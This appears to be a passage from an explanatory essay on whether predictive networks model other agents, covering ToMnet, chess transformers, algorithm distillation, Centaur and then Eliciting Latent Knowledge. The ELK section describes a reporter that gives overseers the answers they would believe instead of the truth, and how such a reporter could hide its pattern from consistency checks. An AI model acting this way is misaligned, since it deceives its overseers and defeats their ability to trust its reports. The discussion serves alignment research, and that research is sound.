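The theorem is so general because it does not require the description to be short. For some pairs of streams, the two agents might need such large memories that the division would save nothing. The researchers accept this, and treat a division as more or less useful depending on the size of its parts. A useful division may not be the only one, and they leave open which one a transformer would favour.

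In their 2026 experiments, Shai and colleagues found separate records even for five processes that never interacted, which nobody would call agents. The agents in the feedback experiments differ from those processes mainly in responding to their inputs. These agents have no goals, and their memories are not about anything outside themselves. To establish that a language model's record of the guard is a record of an agent, researchers would also need to show, for example, that it changes when she sees something new, that it affects the model's predictions of many different things she might do, and that it can differ from the model's record of the facts.

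The "belief" these probes recover is also ambiguous, because it could be the network's uncertainty about the guard or the guard's own uncertainty. Suppose the text makes it 70% likely that the guard saw the thief. The network's belief about her memory is then split 70% to 30%, but she is sure whether she saw the thief. Researchers who took the network's 70% for her confidence would be wrong. A guard who was herself 70% sure of a theft might check the vault, whereas one who had seen the thief would raise the alarm and one who had seen nothing would stay where she was. To predict her well, a network needs probabilities for the different beliefs she might hold, not just a single probability of theft.

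In the transducer experiments, every belief the researchers recovered was the observer's belief about an agent's memory. The agents had no beliefs of their own for the network to represent. The results support the claim that networks learn the predictive state in simple cases, but testing whether they learn an agent's beliefs requires agents that can be mistaken about something.

### A network built to model other agents

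In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict how other agents would move around small grids containing walls and objects. ToMnet saw the whole grid, while some of the agents saw only part of it. The researchers had also trained these agents to estimate where the objects were, so an agent could hold a false belief about something that ToMnet could see.

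They built a bottleneck into the design. One part of ToMnet turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds these lists together to form a "character embedding". Another part combines this with the agent's moves so far in the current episode to form a "mental state embedding":

$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{\text{current}}, e_{\text{char}}).$$

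Here each $\tau$ is the record of one episode, and $f$ and $g$ are learned networks. A final part predicts the agent's next action from the two embeddings and the current grid. ToMnet's weights store what it has learned about agents in general, while anything it has observed about this particular agent's past has to pass through the embeddings. The architecture therefore builds in a division between general knowledge and a separate record of the agent, which other researchers have to search for.

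In the simplest test, the correct prediction is known exactly. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, and ToMnet had to infer these from a few observed moves. The researchers drew the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly they tend to be spread. After an agent has made a given move once, the chance that it will do so again is

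$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{5\alpha + 1}.$$

After an agent has been seen to act once, the correct probability that it will repeat that action is 96% in a group with $\alpha = 0.01$, where most agents nearly always repeat one action, and 25% in a group with $\alpha = 3$, where their choices are more mixed. ToMnet's predictions closely followed the correct ones. When trained on a mixture of groups, it also learned to account for which group an agent probably came from.

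The researchers illustrated the result with character embeddings of only two numbers. ToMnet adds up one pair of numbers per observed move, so five kinds of action have to share two dimensions, and agents with different histories can have similar embeddings. A bottleneck this narrow loses some of the differences between agents. According to information bottleneck theory, training should preserve the differences that matter most for prediction.

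Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet also learned from behaviour alone that agents can act on false beliefs. It passed a version of the Sally–Anne test, in which the correct prediction is that a person will look for an object where she left it, because she doesn't know that someone has moved it. With further training, ToMnet could also output the agents' beliefs directly. If the first position is right, ToMnet should be able to predict mistaken agents, but it could also pass the Sally–Anne test by applying a rule that agents go to wherever they last saw the object.

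Later systems kept separate components for character and mental state but changed how they work. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, which infers social ties from agents' past movements and predicts with more than 80% accuracy where an agent wants to go. Another successor, Trait-ToM, stores an agent's character in "fast weights", temporary changes to the network's own connections, so researchers who looked only at the activations could miss it. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses both of ToMnet's embeddings to help agents cooperate in teams, and averages over past episodes instead of adding them up, so the number of episodes can vary.

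All these systems have a separate record of each agent by design, so they cannot show whether compression would produce one in an ordinary predictor. A more direct test would be to train a plain transformer on the movements of agents with limited sight, whose beliefs researchers can record at every step. They could then check whether the transformer forms a separate record of an agent's beliefs, and whether changing that record changes the predicted movements without changing the transformer's record of the objects.

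## Whether networks carry out the agent's reasoning or only its result

To tell simulation from a shortcut, researchers need to know how the agent reasons, as they do with chess engines. Stockfish, for example, explores sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. A network that simulated Stockfish would go through corresponding steps, while one that used a shortcut might recognise from the arrangement of the pieces that a certain move is usually good.

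### Predicting a search engine without searching

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to predict Stockfish's judgement of a move. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion judgements. They turned Stockfish's score $s$, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

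$$\text{win \%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,s}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn, for example, becomes a 59% chance of winning. The transformer received a position and a move, and predicted which of 128 equal ranges the percentage fell in. To make it play, the researchers ran it on every legal move and chose the move with the highest expected percentage. They used no search outside the network to look further ahead.

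The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and it can't have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. In a tournament between programs, however, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data was rated 2711. Engines that search remain the strongest players. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, though on a different scale from Lichess ratings.

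Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the developers of Leela, similarly describes their work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. However, Ruoss and colleagues examined only the network's answers, not its internal state. The closest they came to examining it was to vary the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of a set of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. A benefit from depth would make sense if successive layers carried out successive steps of a search, but recognising complicated patterns also takes several layers.

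Unfamiliar positions give another kind of evidence, since a search works on any board as long as the rules stay the same. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a similar transformer trained to predict Stockfish's best move. The training data excluded all positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens. On familiar positions, the transformer's moves were always legal and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. In games that started with the back-row pieces shuffled, 96% of its moves were legal, but only 23% matched. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% were legal and 2% matched.

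The network had evidently learned the rules more generally than it had learned good play. This is some evidence against its running a general search, but the results exaggerate the drop in the quality of its play. Many moves are about equally good at the start of a game, and 89% of the transformer's moves from the shuffled positions were among Stockfish's top ten. On puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, where one move is clearly best, it found Stockfish's first choice 68% of the time, compared with 71% on ordinary puzzles. Even a network that searched could do badly on a board with 15 knights if it had learned to score only familiar positions.

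### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero combines a search with a neural network that suggests which moves to explore. In training, the network has to predict how the search divides its effort among the possible moves. If the search explores move $m$ a total of $N(m)$ times, the target probability is

$$P(m)=\frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'}N(m')}.$$

The network therefore predicts an agent that searches, and researchers can study the network with the search switched off. This transformer is also convenient to study because it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word.

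In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for future moves in this state. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about the rook move, which comes two turns later.

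The researchers made a small change to each board, chosen to affect the network's answer strongly and the weaker version's answer only slightly. They then copied the state of one square from the changed board into the network's processing of the original. Unsurprisingly, this had a large effect for the altered square in early layers and for the square of the first move in late layers. But in the middle layers, patching the square where the third move would land also had a large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

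One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry this information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When the researchers set the number controlling the strength of this connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

Other heads follow how particular pieces move. When the third move was a knight move, for example, the researchers blocked what the "knight heads" passed on from the knight's landing square, to stop the network from computing what the knight would do there. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

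These results are much stronger evidence for simulation than good play is, because the network represents a later move and its choice of the first move depends on that representation. But they don't establish that the network searches. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares lines, and they don't claim to know its algorithm. The square of the opponent's reply also had no comparable effect. In 83% of the puzzles the opponent captures on the square of the first move, and the results were weaker in the rest. A network could produce some of these results by storing many patterns of the form "a sacrifice here allows a checkmate there".

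Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was hard to read. The same attention head carried information from the third move to the first and from the fifth move back to earlier ones, so it seems to work on a pattern of moves wherever it occurs in the sequence. One would expect an algorithm to reuse a step in this way.

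Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the third move of one line often raised the probability of the first move of the other, which is some evidence that the network compares different continuations. But a search would treat all continuations by the same procedure, whereas the network's behaviour depended heavily on the type of position. The head that mattered most in one type of puzzle did little in others, and a different head was more active when no checkmate was near. Cruz concludes that the results can't determine whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

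### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

Look-ahead may also be only one of several influences on the network's answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the network's output stage to its state after each layer, to see which move it would have chosen if processing had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final answer was wrong. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles. The network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one, even though nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

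The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The researchers also checked whether the earlier layers had the right answer only because they favoured aggressive moves. They took puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. In 30% of these puzzles, the correct move no longer ranked first after they cut the single connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified.

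Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they adjusted the network's state to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. But on a general set of puzzles, the adjusted network also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before. The adjustment may therefore do more than remove an obstacle to look-ahead, since puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves. The late layers also improve the network's play overall. Its tournament rating was about 2,270 with all its layers and about 1,100 with the last three removed.

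The researchers also ran Leela's search on these puzzles, using its original training settings. The search, which the network was trained to predict, devoted 93% of its effort to the correct move on average, so the network made a prediction error when it chose the safe move. A network can thus contain steps that resemble an agent's reasoning and still mispredict the agent, because other parts of the network also affect its answer.

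In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the computation of a newer Leela network into thousands of features that each respond to something fairly specific, such as the squares an enemy rook defends. In one position, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 29% and another move 36%, although any search would find the checkmate at the first step.

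The researchers changed individual features to see what the network's answer depended on. When they made the network treat h7 as defended by a black rook, the probability it gave the checkmate fell from 29% to 9%. Switching off the feature for White's pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, raised the probability to 91%. Here the network seems to combine many considerations about attack and defence instead of internally playing the move and checking whether the game is over.

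Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two moves shared 7% of the combined set, and under 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. They describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. Some of the separation probably comes from the network's design, which calculates each move's score from the squares where the piece starts and lands. Moves that started on the same square shared 14%. A network could use mostly different features for two moves whether it looked several turns ahead for each or only judged them by appearance.

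Researchers could test for simulation directly by changing the network's value for an imagined position and checking whether its choice changes as it would in a search. Suppose White can play move A, which allows replies leading to positions worth 0.7 and 0.3 to White, or move B, which allows replies leading to positions worth 0.6 and 0.5. The opponent will pick the worse position for White, so a search values A at 0.3 and B at 0.5 and chooses B. A shortcut that averaged over the replies would also choose B, because B averages 0.55 and A averages 0.5. If researchers raised the 0.7 to 0.9 inside the network, a search would still choose B, because the opponent would never allow that position, but the shortcut would switch to A. The experiments on Leela have found squares, connections and features that matter, but not yet separate values for imagined positions that researchers could change in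 this way.

### Players of different skill

A model that predicts human chess games has to predict mistakes as well as good moves, unlike the chess engine Stockfish, which is built to always play well. Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a language model trained on the written moves of human games. Linear probes on its activations recovered the positions of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill. Adding the direction that represented high skill to the activations made the model win up to 2.6 times as often.

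The intervention suggests that the model uses its estimate of the player's skill, which makes that estimate a simple agent model. But it is little evidence of how the model chooses a move. A single number for skill could switch the network between stored habits of weak and strong players, or it could control how thoroughly the network looks ahead.

A model trained on human games can also play better than the humans who played them. Mészáros and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging out the errors of many players. The original work, *Transcendence* (2024) by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, trained transformers only on games between players rated below a set limit. Models with limits of 1000 and 1300 played above those ratings, but only when the researchers made them choose likely moves more often than their predicted probabilities implied. A model with a limit of 1500 did not play above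 its limit.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest divide equally among three mistakes. An accurate predictor gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. Drawing a move from these probabilities produces a typical player, who is right 40% of the time. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling them to add up to one, where $T$ is called the temperature, favours the most common choice:

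$$P_T(m)=\frac{P(m)^{1/T}}{\sum_{m'}P(m')^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the best move is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as each mistake, so the model plays it 99.7% of the time. This works like a vote in which the players' separate mistakes cancel out.

A model can outplay every player in its data without simulating any of them, provided it accurately predicts how often they choose each move. Lowering the temperature makes it favour the most common move, which works like a vote among the players. The vote works badly when players share the same mistake. If 45% of them fall into one trap and 40% find the best move, lowering the temperature far enough makes the model fall into the trap almost every time. Because averaging can explain why a model outplays the players it learned from, that success alone is not evidence that the model has found a better way of reasoning about chess.

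### Predicting a learner

The agents so far have fixed habits, but some agents change as they learn. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin and colleagues recorded the complete training of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, on many related tasks. They then trained a transformer to predict the learner's actions, minimising

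$$-\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the learner's action, $o_t$ is what it observes at that moment, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of its earlier observations, actions and rewards. The history covered several attempts at a task, so a good prediction had to allow for the learner's improvement.

On a new task, the trained transformer improved from one attempt to the next, although its weights stayed fixed. A transformer trained only on experts' actions did not. The first transformer must have learned some procedure for using its experience. It also needed less experience than the original learners, so it had not copied them exactly. The researchers could reduce the experience it needed by leaving steps out of the original learners' recorded histories, which made their progress look faster than it had been.

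To separate copying the learner's method from finding another, one can start with cases where two methods lead to different actions. Suppose a learner keeps an estimate $Q$ of what an action is worth and moves it part of the way towards each new reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q).$$

Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 0 and moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward each reward. If $\alpha$ is one half, its estimate is 0.19 after the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.75 after 0, 0, 1, 1. A learner that used the plain average would get 0.5 both times. If the transformer's predictions depend on the order of the rewards as the first learner's do, it has matched that learner's estimates.

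It may still have reached them by a different route. After $n$ rewards the estimate equals

$$Q_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-i}r_i,$$

and attention can compute a weighted sum like this in one go, much as the transformers trained on Mess3 combined all their evidence at once. An intervention could tell the two apart. In the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, the estimate after two rewards is 0.75. If researchers set the transformer's record of that estimate to 0, a transformer that updates step by step should end with 0 instead of 0.19. A transformer that goes back to the rewards themselves should still end with 0.19.

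A transformer can hardly copy a learner's updates one by one over a long history, because there may be thousands of them, far more than the transformer has layers. Unless a short formula gives the combined effect of many updates, the transformer has to approximate that effect.

Later theory makes the result less surprising but does not settle what trained networks do. Lin, Bai and Mei proved in *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) that transformers can approximate several standard learning algorithms, and that this kind of training leads them to imitate the source algorithm's actions as far as the recorded history allows. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the best action for each task instead of a learner's action. Under the paper's assumptions, the trained model behaves like posterior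 sampling, a method that draws a possible version of the task according to its current probability and acts as if that version were true. No learner in the training data had to use this method, so a predictor can contain a procedure for learning from experience that it did not copy from any agent.

### Predicting people's choices

Claims of simulation are harder to check when the agent is a person, because nobody can write down the person's procedure in advance. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all described in words. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's structure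 or the story around it. After this training, its internal states predicted people's brain activity better than before.

The brain-activity result shows that Centaur's state and the brain carry some of the same information but, like any probe result, it does not show that they process it in the same steps. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and other critics pointed to behaviour that no person would produce. In a memory test, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. A model that reproduced human memory should fail at about the same point as people.

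Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised a different objection by removing or replacing the instructions for several tasks. In some of them, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models, even without the information that participants had used to understand the task. It may have relied on patterns in the sequence of choices. People often repeat a choice, for instance, and a model can learn this without learning why. Using such habits is legitimate prediction because real participants have them, but it weakens the inference from accurate prediction to human-like thought.

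Binz and colleagues also used Centaur in a way that does not require it to think as people do. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and an explicit psychological model did not, then used these cases to improve the explicit model. Centaur's predictions only need to show that a pattern exists, because the explanation comes from the explicit model, whose steps researchers can read. Failures like the one with the digits matter much more if Centaur is used in place of participants in new experiments, because an experiment may depend on a human limit that Centaur lacks.

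### Reading an agent's plan or running the agent

Researchers can also simulate an agent deliberately, by running a copy of it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared this method with reading the agent's internal state. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck. A separate network predicted an agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

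Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, planned by trying out actions in a learned model of the game. Given only the current position and action, the predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time. When it also received the line of play that MuZero had explored most, its accuracy rose to 87%. The other two agents, DRC and IMPALA, did not form explicit plans. Giving the predictor their internal activations helped moderately, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the activations contained plans or because they described the position in a more convenient form.

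For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also ran the agent for five steps in a learned model of the game and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than the explicit plans had for MuZero and Thinker, but the results aren't directly comparable because the researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker. Running MuZero forward would also have taken much more computation, because it searches through 100 simulated steps before every move, whereas its plan comes from a search it has already done.

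The advantage of simulation depended on an accurate model of the game. The researchers made the model worse in three ways, by shrinking it, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, and by showing the player's character slightly out of place. Predictions of the agent's actions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on plans than when they were based on simulation. Chung and colleagues think this is because a simulated agent in a faulty model meets situations it never met in training, and then behaves differently from the real one. A plan with the same faults can still be useful, because the real agent acts on it. Neither method was consistently more robust when the task was to predict whether the agent would step on a particular square.

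A predictor of human text cannot use either method directly, because it has no access to the writer's plan and no copy of the writer to run.

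## Compression and honest answers to questions

A predictor that models people well could answer a question about a scene with the truth or with what an observer would believe. People who train a model to answer questions usually want the truth, but they can only grade its answers against their own beliefs. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a model to report what it has worked out even when nobody can check the answer.

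### Two reporters with the same score

In the version of the vault story that Christiano and colleagues analyse, an AI system operates the vault's locks and traps. Its predictor receives recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. A search then tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief hide the theft with a picture, and the search could choose it because its predicted footage looks perfect.

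The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the picture, so Christiano and colleagues expect the internal state to reflect the tampering somewhere. The reporter, which answers questions from that state, would train on situations that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" models the predictor and the person each as a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor's network may have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts its position into the person's terms. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out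 what a person who saw them would conclude. Despite its name, it need not simulate anyone in the strict sense, because a shortcut to the person's conclusions would work equally well.

When a person understands a situation, what she believes about it is true. The two reporters therefore give the same answer to every training question and have the same loss. They differ only when tampering fools people, and trainers can't label those cases correctly. If some training labels are wrong, the human simulator has an advantage because it can reproduce the mistakes.

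### Penalties on length and computing time

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works whatever form the predictor takes. They reject a method if they can think of one plausible predictor on which it would fail, so their counterexamples describe possible failures, which may not be typical.

A penalty on the length of the reporter's description seems to favour the direct translator, which only has to store how each human concept appears in the predictor's state. A human simulator has to store how people reason with those concepts. But the direct translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones, while the human simulator stays the same length.

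Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by three short rules. The people in their example see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The predictor tracks every cell. A direct translator must store the full pattern of cells for each kind of object, which takes twice as much space if the objects have twice as many cells. The people's rules about how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator may be shorter if the objects are large enough.

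A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The direct translator saves time by reading results the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to work out a person's conclusions from the footage. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, reading enough of them could take longer than working out what a person would think. Christiano and colleagues find this objection less decisive, because trainers might be able to devise questions so hard that direct translation is the fastest way to answer them.

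Trainers could also penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, since it computes the finished footage last. This fails when the predictor can compute what a person will believe before it can compute what will happen. A thief might first rig the camera so that no viewer could notice a theft, and then try to take the diamond. A human simulator can answer "the diamond is safe" as soon as the thief has rigged the camera, but a direct translator has to wait for the outcome.

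### Compressing what the reporter can see

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize in the 2022 competition for proposing to compress the predictor's state, as did an entrant listed only as "P".

As the Alignment Research Center describes the idea, another model turns the predictor's state into a compressed state $Z$. This has to be enough to answer a large set of questions $S$, without allowing detailed guesses about what a person will believe. One version makes $Z$ as small as possible. Another trains a further model to reconstruct the footage from $Z$, and penalises $Z$ if the reconstruction succeeds. In the notation of the information bottleneck, the two versions minimise roughly

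$$\text{loss on } S + \lambda H(Z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{loss on } S + \lambda I(Z;\text{footage}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The hope is that a reporter with only $Z$ can't tell what a person watching the footage would think, so honest answers become its best strategy.

The Center's counterexample is a compressor that does the human simulation itself. The compressor still receives the predictor's full state, including the predicted footage, so it can compute which worlds a person would consider possible after watching the footage and how likely she would think each one is. It then groups the worlds that give the same answers to the questions in $S$ and stores her probabilities for these groups in the shortest possible code, which the reporter only has to decode.

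These answers copy any errors in the labels, and $Z$ reveals nothing beyond what the answers imply. The Center argues that this code beats any that would help a direct translator, because it can leave out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person. In that case, the bottleneck moves the human simulator from the reporter into the compressor but does not remove it.

The Center is unsure whether a compressor could do this in practice. The most straightforward method goes through every possible world, and just 40 independent yes-or-no questions have $2^{40}$ combinations of answers, about a trillion. A real compressor would have to approximate, and direct translation might be the best approximation. In some settings, there are methods that come close to the ideal code with little computation, but the Center counts their availability as a further pessimistic assumption.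 It also accepts that the proposal makes a dishonest reporter's job harder.

In practice, the Center expects the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. Such a mixture could be hard to detect, since the reporter might imitate people only on questions that people can't check.

### A judge who left with the bettor

The example of the bettor who left the room early is a small test of these penalties. Suppose a human judge left with him after tails, tails, heads, and a reporter is asked whether the coin favours heads. The judge's count of heads minus tails is $-1$, so she would answer "no". The predictor's input also includes the four heads that followed, so its count is 3 and the honest answer is "yes".

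Over all possible runs of seven flips, the two counts have the same sign 86.8% of the time. In those runs, a reporter that uses either count gives the answer that all the evidence supports. If trainers use only such runs, a direct translator and a human simulator both get full marks. If they instead mark every run by the judge's opinion, the direct translator loses marks on the other 13.2%.

Each count is equally likely to be positive or negative, so storing the sign of either takes exactly one bit. A penalty on size alone therefore favours neither the judge's answer nor the honest one. A penalty on information about the flips the judge saw favours the honest answer. The judge's answer depends only on those three flips and carries one bit of information about them. The honest answer also depends on the later flips, so it carries only 0.52 bits about the first three. Trainers would have to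 apply this penalty to runs where the signs differ, but they wouldn't need to know the right answers for those runs.

Simulating the human takes fewer bits than answering honestly when the questions require a richer state. Suppose the reporter is also asked how many of the last four flips were heads. The judge didn't see them, so her best guess is three if she thinks the coin favours heads and one if she doesn't. Her answers to both questions still take only one bit. Even her exact probabilities take at most two bits, because they follow from her count, which has four possible values. The honest answers to the two questions take 2.66 bits on average. A size penalty would now favour the human simulator, as the Center's counterexample requires.

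The penalty on reconstruction still favours honesty, because the honest answers reveal only 0.61 bits about the flips the judge saw. But this depends on the footage not showing the other flips. If it showed all seven and she couldn't make out the last four, the honest answers would reveal 2.66 bits of the footage, and the judge's answers would reveal one bit. Either situation could arise in the vault, where a theft may leave no trace on camera or may leave a clue that a person can't interpret.

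Compressing the predictor itself could be worse, because there might be no knowledge left to elicit. If a picture hides the theft forever and the predictor only has to predict the camera footage, the theft and an uneventful night lead to the same future footage, so they share a predictive state. A predictor with the smallest sufficient state would have to represent the tampering while computing what the actions do, but could discard that information afterwards. Real networks may discard less. Retaining information about the theft could also help a predictor that had to predict footage from a second camera outside the vault.

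### When the predictor already models people

The human simulators described so far have to store their own account of how people reason. A predictor trained on human behaviour already contains much of that account, and the reporter may be able to use it. This is called the weight-sharing argument because the predictor and reporter would share weights, or parameters. Christiano and colleagues think such sharing is almost inevitable if the two are trained together.

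Suppose, with invented figures, that a model of human reasoning takes a million bits to describe and a direct translator takes 200,000. If the human simulator has to include its own model of human reasoning, it is at least five times as long as the direct translator, so a penalty on length favours the direct translator, which answers honestly. If the predictor already contains that model, the human simulator might need only 1,000 bits to locate it and supply it with the footage, and the same penalty would favour the human simulator.

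If compression forces a predictor to model people, as the first position holds, then by this argument it also has the unwelcome effect of making it easier for a reporter to say what people would believe. This could happen even if the predictor doesn't carry out human reasoning, because a record of the guard's beliefs would be enough for a reporter to answer as she would. A predictor that relied on narrow shortcuts might give the reporter less to reuse, although some shortcuts could still supply the answers people would give.

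Christiano and colleagues nonetheless set weight sharing aside. It had been the main example in Christiano's earlier writing, but they came to think the harder case is a reporter that models people on its own. A reporter that couldn't use the predictor's model of people could still learn its own. If the predictor's concepts were so unfamiliar that direct translation took two million bits, a human simulator that needed just over a million would still be shorter. A method that handled this case must rely on something other than length, and they expect it to work much the same way wherever the model of people came from. The case without sharing also requires fewer assumptions, since it applies to predictors in any domain.

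These are good reasons for theorists to concentrate on the harder case, but they don't make weight sharing less likely in practice. Weight sharing may be the more immediate problem for language models. They learn many of their concepts from human writing, which could keep direct translation fairly short, and they also learn a great deal from that writing about what people believe.

### Using consistency to shorten the honest reporter

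Christiano had earlier tried to favour honest answers in a 2021 post, "Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers". It used consistency between answers to reduce how much training has to specify about the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues later described a more general version, in which training specifies only part of the reporter and a search fills in the rest so that its answers are consistent.

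Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. A direct translator could store a complete rule for recognising the arrangements of quarks that make up diamonds. A shorter one would store only that diamonds are some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly, and occurs in the Earth's mantle. It would then search for a rule that fits this description. If a few facts are enough to identify diamonds, this translator could be shorter than a human simulator, which needs everything people know about diamonds.

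The search could also fill the gap with a rule that predicts what people would call a diamond, and this rule would fit the same facts. The stored part therefore has to exclude human simulators. Researchers could use training to look for a short description that does this, but nobody has shown that one exists.

A closely related method uses the reporter to shorten the description of the predictor. Let $L(R)$ be the reporter's length, $L(P)$ the predictor's, and $L(A)$ the length of the simplest alternative predictor with which the reporter would still give plausible answers. The total penalty is

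$$L(R)+L(P)-L(A).$$

A human simulator works with any predictor that produces plausible footage, so $A$ can be simple and the deduction is small. A direct translator gives nonsensical answers unless the predictor's variables mean what the translator assumes. In the best case for honesty, no alternative is simpler than the real predictor, so $L(A)$ equals $L(P)$ and the direct translator is penalized only for its own length.

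A human simulator could earn the same deduction by storing a copy of the predictor and answering sensibly only when the real one matches it. Its penalty would then be about $L(\text{human simulator})+L(P)$. So even in the best case, the method favours a direct translator only if

$$L(\text{direct translator}) < L(\text{human simulator})+L(P).$$

In the Game of Life, the predictor can follow an enormous number of cells with a few short rules. $L(P)$ is then small, and the method gives little help to a direct translator that is much longer than its rival.

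Comparing a reporter's answers across many situations might also expose a human simulator. Suppose an innocent-looking action is really a step in hacking the camera. When the system takes it, tampering hides what happened 49% of the time and the system really protects the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of these cases. A person who doesn't understand the hack considers tampering and real protection equally likely explanations. A human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time, compared with about 6% if they were independent. A direct translator reports the true figures, in which the two are independent.

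People could notice the odd pattern without knowing how the hack works. Christiano and colleagues describe how a dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but it would need extra computation to work out where people's expectations are wrong. They think some check of this kind might make honesty take less computation than dishonesty, but they had not found one that was certain to.

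### Making predictions depend on the answers

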